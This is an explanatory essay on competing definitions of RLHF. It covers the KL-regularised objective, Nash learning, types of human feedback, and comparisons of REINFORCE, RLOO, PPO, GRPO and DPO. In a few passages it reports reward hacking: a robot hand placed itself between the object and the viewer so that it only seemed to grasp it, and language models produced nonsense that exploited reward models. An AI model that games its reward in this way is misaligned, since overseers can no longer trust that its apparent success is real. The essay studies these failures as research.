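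They point out that reinforcement learning degenerates without the KL term, while Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a different divergence and is not equivalent to reinforcement learning, gets results comparable with KL-penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that minimising a divergence, rather than maximising reward, explains the success.

If KL-regularized RL is a form of Bayesian inference, the case for defining RLHF as an objective is much stronger, because the target posterior is defined independently of any training algorithm. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* shows that learning a policy within ε of the best is equivalent to learning the posterior to a KL accuracy of ε/β, where β is the weight on the KL penalty.

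The equivalence concerns the optimum, though, and training usually stops well before reaching it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the policy has drifted a set distance. It cites experiments in which the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given distance but not the true reward. The paper expresses doubt that the formal result holds for early stopping, but adds that such limiting results are only suggestive about practice anyway. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in Anthropic's experiments, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help with choosing training settings.

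The Bayesian reading also suggests a way to solve the objective without training anything. A developer could sample from the frozen reference model and keep A 14% of the time, B 37% of the time and C always. The kept answers would follow π* exactly, and each would take about 2.6 samples on average. Korbak and colleagues treat filtering of this general kind as another way to approximate the posterior. Few people would call this method RLHF, even though it fits the definition. A defender of the definition can require that the solution be a trained model, but that puts part of the procedure back into the definition.

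### Cases that do not fit

The formula also contains nothing about people. Korbak and colleagues note that earlier work used the same objective under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". Because r can be any score, the definition needs a clause about where the reward comes from. Wu and colleagues supply one by characterizing RLHF as learning from preferences instead of rewards, with a target that includes a KL penalty.

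Preferences determine only the differences between scores, so all the rewards for a prompt can shift up or down together. This doesn't undermine the definition. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, proves that reward functions differing only by such shifts have the same optimal policy. In the formula, a shift multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels. But the shift does change the value of the objective, as Chi and colleagues show, so algorithms that use that value have to fix the shift by convention.

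A strict version of the objective view would exclude the 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, which most people cite as RLHF's origin, because its method had no reference model from which to measure a KL penalty. Yet Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, call that method the "canonical form of RLHF", and Xiong and colleagues credit it with popularising standard RLHF.

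Setting β to zero would let the definition include it again. But then the optimum is whatever behaviour scores highest, the Bayesian reading fails, and the faster learning rates no longer hold. The objective would also have to cover tasks with many steps, such as Atari games, which single-step bandits do not describe.

Theorists also use the name for objectives with penalties other than KL. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) has "RLHF" in its title and covers a broader family of penalties that includes KL.

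Nash learning from human feedback challenges the other half of the objective, the reward. Munos and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, train a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. They then look for a policy whose answers beat or tie with those of any rival policy on average:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; \mathcal{P}(\pi \succ \pi')$$

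This is a Nash equilibrium, a point in a two-player game where neither player can gain by changing strategy. The version they train with keeps a KL penalty for each player, and they prove that it has exactly one equilibrium.

They gave up the single score because scores cannot represent cyclic preferences. Their example has three answers, here called J, K and L, and three groups of people. The first group always prefers K to J, the second J to L, and the third L to K. Each group is indifferent between the other pairs. If the groups are equally large, K beats J, J beats L, and L beats K, each two times in three, so no set of scores can put each answer above the one it beats.

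Kaufmann and colleagues likewise describe the imposed ordering as a decisive disadvantage of the usual models. The ordering also makes "the reward" depend on which answers people compared. If the dataset compares only K with J and L with K, the Bradley-Terry model fits those results perfectly by scoring L highest and J lowest, even though people prefer J to L when they see that pair. More labels for the same two pairs would not correct this. The objective is precise once someone specifies r, but in a case like this the raters' preferences alone do not determine r.

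Munos and colleagues draw a further contrast that is less convincing, because it leaves out the KL penalty on the reward side. If the first group is slightly smaller than the others, the reward model scores J slightly above the rest. A policy that only maximises reward then always answers J, while the Nash policy still gives each answer about a third of the time. Suppose the first group makes up 30.3% of people, raters compare all pairs equally often, and the reference model gives each answer a third of the time. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives J only about 34% of the time when β is 1, but about 79% of the time when β is 0.02, so the concern is real when the penalty is weak.

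Their experiment does not settle which approach is better. When Google's PaLM 2 judged summaries of Reddit posts, the best Nash variant beat the reward-based baseline about 60% of the time. A variant trained only to beat the original fine-tuned model won about 15% of the time against the same baseline. Munos and colleagues say they aimed to show that the method can work in practice, not that it is superior, because the two approaches used different learned models.

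Researchers disagree about whether Nash learning is RLHF. Its inventors present it as an alternative to RLHF, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as replacing RLHF's reward model. Kaufmann and colleagues, however, discuss it as part of RLHF theory, and Wu and colleagues define RLHF to include it, treating Bradley-Terry rewards as a special case. Yao and colleagues say they study "reward-based RLHF", which implies that some RLHF is not reward-based.

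Defining RLHF as an objective therefore prescribes a meaning for the term more than it describes how people use it. This is reasonable for theorists, whose proofs require it, and the definition covers much of the work on language models since 2019. But it is a poor guide to what other writers mean, and sometimes to what the same writer means a few pages later. Raheja and Pochhi define the RLHF objective carefully, but they also describe the standard RLHF pipeline as three stages ending in PPO, and their table of methods lists "PPO/RLHF" as one entry and DPO as another.

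## The view that RLHF covers all training on human feedback

The broad view defines RLHF by its use of human feedback, which the formula for the objective leaves out. Kaufmann and colleagues state this view most clearly in their survey, where RLHF is any approach in which human feedback defines the objective of a reinforcement learning agent. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function before training begins, whereas in RLHF, on this view, the agent has to learn its objective from people's reactions to its behaviour.

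This view includes most of the work that is hard to classify under the narrower definitions. Christiano and colleagues' work on simulated robots counts as RLHF even though it used no reference model, as does Nash learning, which has no reward model. The view also roughly matches what a newcomer would guess the term means.

### What counts as feedback

Kaufmann and colleagues defined RLHF by comparing it with two older terms. Preference-based reinforcement learning covers relative judgements, such as which of two things is better. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a term Christiano introduced in 2016, covers absolute judgements on some of the agent's experience. Kaufmann and colleagues count both as RLHF and add four kinds of feedback that neither covers. The table gives their list, with an example of each kind. A trajectory is the sequence of situations and actions in one stretch of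 behaviour.

| Feedback | What a person might do | Older term that covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two trajectories | Watch two clips of a robot and pick the better one | Preference-based |
| Ranking of trajectories | Put several clips in order from best to worst | Preference-based |
| State preference | Say which of two chess positions is better | Preference-based |
| Action preference | Say which of two moves is better in the same position | Preference-based |
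| Binary critique | Mark one action as good or bad | Semi-supervised |
| Scalar feedback | Give one attempt a score of 4 out of 7 | Semi-supervised |
| Correction | Push a robot's arm onto a better path | Neither |
| Action advice | Tell the agent to turn left here | Neither |
| Implicit feedback | Frown at what the agent is doing | Neither |
| Natural language | Write "you were too close to the glass" | Neither |

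Some projects in the survey use feedback very different from a rater clicking on the better answer. Cabi and colleagues (2020) had people watch a recording and draw a curve with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. Wang and colleagues (2020) inferred critiques from brain signals. Cui and colleagues (2021) learned from people's faces and gestures. They first gave people an incentive to want a known outcome, so that they could match reactions to rewards, and then trained the agent on the reactions. In two projects from 2024, a language model wrote the reward function as Python code and revised it after people commented on the resulting behaviour.

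These signals look too different to belong under one name. The best argument that they do belong together comes from a framework that Jeon and colleagues proposed in 2020, which treats every kind of feedback as a choice. The person picks one option c from a set, each option stands for some behaviour, and options that stand for better behaviour are more likely choices. In its simplest form:

$$P(c) = \frac{e^{r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(c')}}$$

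Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. When the person chooses between two clips, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. A correction counts as a choice of the new path over the old one. A sentence counts as a choice among the things the person could have said, each of which fits some behaviours and rules out others.

Even an emergency stop can count as feedback. Suppose a robot is about to carry out a plan, and the learner thinks it equally likely that the person values the plan at +2 or at −2, with standing still worth 0. The formula gives a 12% chance of a stop in the first case and 88% in the second. If the person hits the button, the learner should be 88% confident that the plan was bad, even though the person only wanted to prevent an accident. Kaufmann and colleagues class stops as supplementary feedback, because they are too rare and carry too little information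 to train a reward model alone.

The framework supports the broad view because it gives the types of feedback a common mathematical form, but it does not make them interchangeable. Kaufmann and colleagues report that comparisons are generally easier to give than scores and less prone to inconsistency, since the second clip provides a fixed baseline. But each comparison carries little information, and reward models trained on comparisons can reward irrelevant features of the behaviour. People may also act differently when they mean to teach than when they are pursuing a goal, so a learner may need to distinguish the two.

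### What Kaufmann and colleagues leave out

Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not agree on these terms and that the survey's definitions are an interpretation of current usage. The survey also covers much less than its definition of RLHF allows. It is limited to methods that learn a reward model and use human feedback as the only source of information about the goal. The feedback must arrive interactively during training, and the agent must be able to continue without waiting for it.

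They present the reward model as a limit on the survey's scope, not on the meaning of "RLHF". They call optimising a policy directly from feedback "RLHF without reward learning", and say researchers hardly practised it for a long time. They are less careful with the last condition, which they say "distinguishes RLHF from more direct methods" of involving people. That condition would exclude TAMER and COACH, whose trainers respond while the agent acts, even though both learn their goal entirely from a person's approval, which is all the broad definition requires.

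Demonstrations are harder to classify. Kaufmann and colleagues separate RLHF from imitation, in which people show the agent what to do instead of reacting to what it did. By that standard, the first stage of InstructGPT is not RLHF. But a correction is both a reaction and an example. When a person fixes a robot's path, Jain and colleagues (2015) treat the new path as a demonstration, while Jeon and colleagues suggest treating the fix as a comparison in which the person prefers the new path to the original. The person does the same thing in both cases, so whether a method is RLHF in the broad sense can also depend on what the algorithm does with the person's input.

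### Three steps, or any overseer

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, are almost as broad about the feedback but stricter about the training. They use RLHF for methods that collect human feedback, fit a reward model to it and optimise a policy against that model. Supervised fine-tuning is not one of the steps, and even pretraining is optional. In slightly simplified notation, their first step is:

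$$y = f(H, x, \varepsilon), \qquad x \sim \pi$$

The policy produces an example x, which may be one output or several. A person, H, responds with feedback y, and ε is random noise. The function f can stand for a click, a score or a written comment.

The notation also includes the assumption that the person's desires follow a reward function that nobody can observe. Feedback is then evidence about the goal, and it can be misleading. Lambert similarly calls preference data a "proxy signal". Kaufmann and colleagues write that feedback defines the objective, which taken literally would mean that it can never be wrong. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters watched flat images of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the raters' viewpoint, where it appeared to be grasping the object. It succeeded if the feedback defines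 the objective, but failed if the raters wanted the object grasped. Kaufmann and colleagues presumably mean "define" loosely, since they list exploiting errors in human judgement among the possible pitfalls of RLHF.

How broadly RLHF is defined affects which of its problems count as fundamental. Casper and colleagues sort the problems into tractable ones and fundamental ones, and call a problem fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF. One of their fundamental problems is that people judge difficult work badly. They cite an experiment in which evaluators with unlimited time still missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. If a developer gives evaluators an AI tool that points out errors, someone who takes RLHF to mean unaided human judgement will say that the developer has switched to another method, while someone with a broader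 definition will say that the developer has improved RLHF. This disagreement is one reason why the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems has to be soft, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge it is.

In December 2022, Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research used "RLHF" broadly, to mean reinforcement learning on any overseer's evaluations, whether or not the overseer was an unaided human. He said he did not know whether this usage was unreasonable and did not much care, but he defended it on the grounds that people already seemed to talk this way. Under this definition, the overseer can be a person working with AI tools, and perhaps something other than a person.

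Shlegeris accepted that this broad usage makes RLHF a very general technique. He compared it to backpropagation, the standard method for computing how to adjust a neural network's parameters. Any plan for making advanced AI safe would probably use backpropagation, but nobody would call backpropagation a safety plan. The *compendium of problems with rlhf* adopts a proposal from the researcher known as Davidad to use two names, "Vanilla-RLHF-Plan" for the kind of training ChatGPT had and "Broadly-Construed-RLHF" for RLHF as one building block of something larger.

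### The objection that the term leaves the reward undefined

Oliver Habryka, who heads the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure, considered RLHF a fancier name for reinforcement learning. In his view, the term leaves open almost everything about how people decide which rewards to give. He saw no difference in principle between RLHF and the way people have always trained animals. In practice, he added, developers hired online workers who thought about each item for a few seconds.

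The *Compendium of problems with RLHF* repeats this objection under the line "RLHF is not a specification, only a process", and replaces Habryka's "reinforcement learning" with "preference learning". These are different things, as the disputes over the term show, but the objection works equally well with either because neither phrase specifies what people prefer or why.

Jacob Hilton, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI, agreed that whether RLHF produces a system with the right goals depends entirely on what people reward. But he rejected Habryka's account of the practice, because he thought most of the work was getting people to reward the right thing. His main example was *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), which trained GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions with references.

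That project used 56 contractors, most of them with at least an undergraduate degree. Candidates completed a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The contractors received a video and a detailed instruction document. They were paid by the hour, and Casper and colleagues point out that raters paid per example have a reason to cut corners. A comparison took about ten minutes on average, so the roughly 21,500 comparisons in the dataset represent some 3,600 hours of work.

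In the full procedure, a contractor read the first answer, rated how trustworthy its references were, and marked how well each claim was supported and whether it was relevant. After doing the same for the second answer, the contractor compared the two on several qualities and gave an overall verdict. Contractors judged whether a claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge. They did not have to check the facts themselves, because independent research would have been slow and subjective. For most of the project, contractors had to complete the whole procedure for only a tenth of the comparisons and had to give only the overall verdict for the rest.

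Habryka conceded that "minutes" was right and "seconds" was wrong, though he still thought these contractors differed little from ordinary online workers. His original figure does fit the 2017 experiments, in which raters took three to five seconds per pair of clips. A WebGPT comparison took at least 120 times as long, yet both are called RLHF. Hilton estimated that the difference between Habryka's first description and what actually happened accounted for about a third of the effort on WebGPT, or two thirds counting the work on references.

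Habryka has a better case if one looks only at what reached the training algorithm. Nakano and colleagues used just the final verdict, and they merged "much better" with "better". Ten minutes of reading and marking therefore became one of three outcomes (the first answer won, the second won or they tied), which carries at most 1.6 bits of information. The researchers also tried training the reward model to predict some of the other ratings, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy.

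But what the button meant depended on the instructions. Contractors had to check first for unsupported claims, then whether the answer addressed the main question, and only later for extra helpful information and coherence. If that order were reversed, the same people using the same software would reward different answers. Nakano and colleagues evidently saw this. When they compared WebGPT's answers with the most popular answers on Reddit, they worried that their criteria might not match those of real users, so they hired new contractors and gave them minimal instructions.

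The choice of people matters too. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT's training aligned it to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to human values in general. Casper and colleagues add that about half of that group were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34. OpenAI had selected contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. Casper and colleagues call the instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", and in 2023 they knew of no public research into how different instructions would change the result.

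Even carefully selected contractors with long instructions did not share a single standard. WebGPT's contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time, counting a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another at about the same rate on different tasks. Poor feedback can still harm the trained model. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), Stiennon and colleagues blamed low-quality feedback for problems that Ziegler and colleagues had found in their own summarisers. The two projects used much the same algorithm.

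Habryka's objection therefore holds against the broad definition, but less well against the practice. In this broad sense, "RLHF" means that people set the method's target. That rules out a hand-written reward function, which is a real distinction, but it doesn't specify who the people were, what they were told to look for or how long they had. The narrower definitions don't specify these things either. A reader who knew β and every PPO setting would still not know what InstructGPT's contractors liked.

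Another reason WebGPT is an awkward example of RLHF is that its best model was trained without reinforcement learning. The model learned to imitate contractors' demonstrations. It wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained on human feedback picked one.

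## Whether RLHF is reinforcement learning

Some researchers doubt that RLHF should be called reinforcement learning, even when developers use a reinforcement learning algorithm, as they did for InstructGPT. The best known is Andrej Karpathy, a former researcher at OpenAI and Tesla, who wrote in August 2024 that RLHF is "just barely RL".

### Karpathy's Go example

*RLHF is just barely RL* (Karpathy, 2024) compares RLHF with the training of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo played games, adjusted itself to win more of them and eventually beat the best human players. Karpathy then imagines training it with RLHF. Developers would show people two board positions and ask which they liked better, a judgment Karpathy calls a "vibe check". They would collect perhaps 100,000 of these judgments and train a reward model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning would then teach the program to play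 moves that led to positions that the reward model scored highly.

He expects this to fail for two reasons. First, people may like positions that do not lead to a win, so the program would pursue the wrong goal. Second, and much worse in his view, the reward model is a huge neural network that has seen only a small share of possible positions. Some bad positions will get very high scores by chance, and training will quickly steer the program toward them.

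Karpathy thinks that language models have both problems. Raters reward answers that look good, which may not be the ones that solve the task. After enough training, a model may respond to many prompts with something like "The the the the the the" because the reward model scores it highly. Developers can add those responses to the reward model's training data, but further training will produce other nonsense that scores highly. They therefore have to stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps. Training on Go doesn't have this limit because a program can't game the rule for who wins.

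He still considers RLHF worth doing, mainly because judging is easier than writing. An average rater would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but could pick the best of several.

Karpathy makes a good argument that RLHF has a poor reward, but a method with a poor reward can still be reinforcement learning. His own account of the Go example includes the step "you run RL with respect to it". The first of his two problems also depends on the task. People's reactions are close to being the goal when the task is to write a joke, but they are a bad substitute for the goal when the task is to write a mathematical proof.

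Karpathy added that nobody had convincingly demonstrated "actual RL" on a production language model, in an open domain and at scale. That has since changed. In December 2025, he described reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks, as the "de facto new major stage" of training (quoted in Willison, 2025). Lambert reports that DeepSeek trained its R1 model this way "until convergence", and that developers have since put rapidly growing amounts of computing into reinforcement learning, including for coding agents. Karpathy had given rewriting Java code in Python as an example of a task with no objective reward, but developers can now score it by running tests.

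Andrej Karpathy later became suspicious of reinforcement learning's reward functions in general, calling them "super sus", according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. If they are all easy to game, then being easy to game cannot be what separates RLHF from real reinforcement learning.

In *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, Habryka made the opposite complaint, that RLHF is only a fancier name for reinforcement learning. He and Karpathy agree that the reward comes from raters' impressions. But Karpathy reserves the term "reinforcement learning" for training on a reward that measures success, while Habryka applies it to training on any reward. Habryka's usage is closer to the standard technical definition, which takes the reward as given, whether it is good or bad.

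### One prompt, one response, one score

A more technical doubt concerns the structure of the task. In the standard problem, an agent acts over T steps. At step t it is in a state s, takes an action a and receives a reward r, and it tries to maximise the total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The table follows Lambert's comparison of standard reinforcement learning with RLHF for language models and uses his example of an agent that pushes a cart to balance a pole on it.

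| | Balancing a pole | RLHF on a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained model |
| State | Position and speed of the cart, angle and rotation of the pole | A prompt from a dataset |
| Action | One push, left or right | A whole response |
| Effect on the next state | The push moves the cart and the pole | None, because the next prompt comes from the dataset |
| Reward | A fixed rule, often applied at every step | One score from a learned model |
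| Discounting | Usually | Usually none (γ = 1) |

With a single step, the sum has one term, and the agent maximises the expected score of its response, minus any KL penalty. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. Each possible response is an action, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, so the learner cannot try them all and has to generalise.

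In *RLHF without RL* (2024), Panchenko concludes that RLHF is not really reinforcement learning, or at least not the online kind. One reason is that RLHF lacks sequential decisions, though Panchenko concedes that a contextual bandit is a form of single-step reinforcement learning. Panchenko is more troubled by where the information comes from. A robot learns new things from its environment. In RLHF, the policy writes the responses and a frozen reward model scores them, so the only new information is in the preference labels that trained the reward model.

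This second argument would exclude too much, including programs that learn Go by playing themselves. Such a program gets no information from outside either, because the rules determine who wins and the developers already had the rules. It still has to play to discover which moves win, just as a language model has to write responses to discover which ones score well. The argument also fits less well when developers keep collecting human labels during training. Anthropic's team collected new ones roughly every week, on responses from the latest policies.

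Karpathy's objection and the bandit objection also apply to different cases. Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots acted over many steps, so the bandit objection doesn't apply to them, but Karpathy's does because they learned from a model of human preferences. Only the bandit objection applies to a language model that answers one maths problem and gets a point for the right answer.

### The same response, token by token

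Developers can also describe a single response as a task with many steps. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added. The reward model scores only the finished response, but the KL penalty applies to every token:

$$r_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

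Suppose a response has three tokens and a score of 1, β is 0.1, and the logarithms for the three tokens are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3. The token rewards are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, which add up to 0.96. Treating the response as a single action gives the same result, 1 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.96, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

This also explains why developers leave out discounting. With γ at 0.99, the first token of a 300-token response would get about 5% as much credit for the final score as the last token. Lambert sees no principled reason for that, since the score is for the whole response. He adds that discounting may become relevant again for agents that search the web or run code, because each of those actions affects what comes next.

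The total reward is the same in both descriptions, but the token-level one lets an algorithm give tokens different amounts of credit or blame. If a good answer contains one wrong date, a value function might lower its prediction of the reward at the date, and training would discourage that token more than the others. An algorithm that treats the response as one action gives every token the same credit or blame.

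### REINFORCE, RLOO, PPO and GRPO

The algorithms developers use for this stage are all policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of sampled responses or tokens according to their advantages. They differ mostly in how they estimate the advantage and how they limit the size of the change.

REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, is the simplest:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - b)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

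The gradient of log π is the direction in parameter space that makes the response more likely. R is the response's reward, including the KL penalty, and b is a baseline, such as the average reward so far. Without a baseline, if all rewards were positive, training would push up the probability of every sampled response, with a stronger push for higher rewards. That works on average but makes training noisy. Subtracting b reduces the noise without changing the average update, as long as b does not depend on the response being scored.

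REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples K responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the other K − 1 as the baseline for each one:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j\Big)\nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)\right]$$

PPO's clipped objective, which InstructGPT's training used, takes a separate advantage for each token. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward still to come from that token onwards, G, minus the value function's prediction of it, V:

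$$A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$$

The value function is usually about as large as the policy, so developers may have to hold four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps PPO's clip but drops the value function. It compares each response with its group, like RLOO, and then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

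$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right], \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Here ρ is the same probability ratio as in PPO, and |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The KL penalty is a separate term, so r is the score alone.

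*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as needing no estimated reward model. This is a mistake, or at least confusing, because GRPO removes the value function. Its rewards can come from a learned reward model or from an automatic check.

Suppose that a model writes four responses to each of two prompts. On the first prompt the rewards are well spread out. On the second they have the same pattern, but the gaps are a tenth as large. Leaving the KL penalty aside, the advantages are:

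| Response | Reward, first prompt | RLOO | GRPO | Reward, second prompt | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −2.67 | −1.07 | 2.8 | −0.27 | −1.07 |
| B | 2 | −1.33 | −0.53 | 2.9 | −0.13 | −0.53 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 3.3 | 0.40 | 1.60 |

Response D to the first prompt has a reward of 6 and the other three average 2, so RLOO gives it an advantage of 6 − 2 = 4. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four rewards, 3, and divides by their standard deviation, 1.87, to get 1.60.

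RLOO makes a much smaller update on the second prompt, while GRPO treats the two alike. If the scores come from a noisy reward model, the small gaps on the second prompt may be noise, which GRPO would amplify. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Lambert describes a variant without this division, Dr. GRPO, and shows that its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor of K/(K − 1), which is 4/3 in the example.

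Because GRPO divides by response length, a wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.01 per token if it is 100 tokens long but only −0.0025 if it is 400 tokens long. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, argue that this encourages long wrong answers and that researchers have mistaken the extra length for better reasoning.

PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE are more alike than their formulas make them look. On the first update after sampling, the policy has not changed, so every ratio ρ is 1 and clipping has no effect. On that update, PPO and GRPO take the same kind of step as REINFORCE but compute advantages differently. *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) finds that many of their successors also have a similar policy-gradient form.

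### Whether the choice of algorithm matters

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO, then still the usual choice, solved a problem RLHF did not have. PPO's designers wanted to prevent large, noisy updates from wrecking policies that started from random parameters. A fine-tuned language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so its updates should be less erratic.

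Their experiments supported this. PPO's clip affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and removing it either slightly improved the results or made no difference. PPO also has a setting, λ, that controls how much it relies on the value function's estimates rather than the actual reward. Reward fell steadily as they increased that reliance.

They then compared the algorithms on summaries of Reddit posts and on Anthropic's dialogue data, using the same reward model for every algorithm within each setting. The table shows the percentage of cases in which GPT-4, used in place of human judges, preferred the trained model's response to one from the dataset.

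| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| Token-level policy gradient without the clip | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE on whole responses | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Fine-tuning on the best of four responses | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RLOO with four responses | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

Treating each token as an action gained nothing over treating the whole response as a single action. The size of PPO's deficit is harder to trust. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO. This suggests that something went wrong in the PPO run, and better tuning might have improved its results considerably. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not check GPT-4's judgments against human ones, or test whether the policies were exploiting flaws in the reward model.

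Researchers disagree about what counts as reinforcement learning. Some call fine-tuning on the best of several responses "RL-free", while Meta's researchers classed nearly the same procedure as reinforcement learning when they trained Llama 2.

Later work on maths problems, where the reward is an automatic check, also found the clip unnecessary. Carrino, Sassella and colleagues (2026), in *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?*, removed parts of GRPO one at a time and trained three small models on 1,800 school maths problems. Without the clip and the ratio, the average score on five English maths tests rose from 25.6 to 26.5 for the smallest model and from 37.3 to 38.3 for the largest. These gains are weak evidence of an improvement, because they are small and one of the tests seems to have only 40 questions.

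Removing the group comparison did more damage. With raw rewards, the largest model scored 30.9, down from 32.8 before training. Ignoring the below-average responses hurt the smallest model most, lowering its score from 19.8 before training to 17.0. So comparing responses within a group and learning from the below-average ones seem to matter more than the features that distinguish PPO.

Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO, as people use it on language models, amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning. Their alternative samples responses from the current model, then makes the correct ones more probable and the incorrect ones less probable, with equal weights. On a test of school maths, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.5% with this method, 92.1% with GRPO and 91.8% with PPO. The gap was wider on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model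 scored 65.9% with their method and 71.4% with GRPO.

Apart from details such as the clip and skipping prompts where every response got the same mark, their alternative is REINFORCE with a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so their result does not show that reinforcement learning was absent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning copies examples chosen in advance. It does not learn from the model's own attempts or train the model against any response.

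Fewer recent comparisons use a learned reward model, as RLHF does. In *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026), GRPO reached a competitive reward on Anthropic's dialogue data but drifted roughly twice as far from the reference model as PPO did. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces clipping with a different limit on policy changes and reports faster gains and a higher final reward than GRPO on two models. But that reward is the reward model's own score, which would also rise if the policy exploited flaws in the reward model.

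The choice of algorithm may matter more when the task has many steps. In *AgentGym-RL* (2025), agents acted over many turns in text-based games and web searches. GRPO beat a REINFORCE variant, and even a 3-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO outscored a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the variant. The paper credits GRPO's "learned baseline", which is odd because GRPO's baseline is just an average. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026), by contrast, found that GRPO runs often collapsed, while REINFORCE and PPO converged. PPO did better on questions that needed one fact and GRPO on questions that needed several.

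*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports that rankings of algorithms reverse as models get larger, so the small-model results above may not hold for the largest systems.

Implementation details can also have as much effect as the algorithm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that two newer loss functions clearly beat a GRPO variant, and that using higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61.

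Pan (2026), in *Probe the Harness*, compared SAN with truncated importance sampling, two methods for training on responses from an out-of-date version of the model. SAN finished ahead in two code bases. Pan then found four problems in the set-up. For example, the random seed for the data never reached the truncated importance sampling runs, and a queue reused its first batch for 33 updates. After Pan checked the set-up, the two methods tied in one code base, and SAN kept a lead in the other.

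## Whether training directly on preference pairs counts as RLHF

PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE all need something to score a model's responses, and in RLHF that has usually been a reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning algorithm. Its loss is much like the one used to train a reward model.

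*Direct Preference Optimization* introduced DPO in May 2023. Lambert recounts in *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that researchers needed some months to find settings that worked, including surprisingly low learning rates. Developers then used DPO or a variant on many well-known models, such as Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 and Llama 3 Instruct. Whether those models were trained with RLHF depends partly on whether DPO counts as RLHF.

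### From the objective to a loss on pairs

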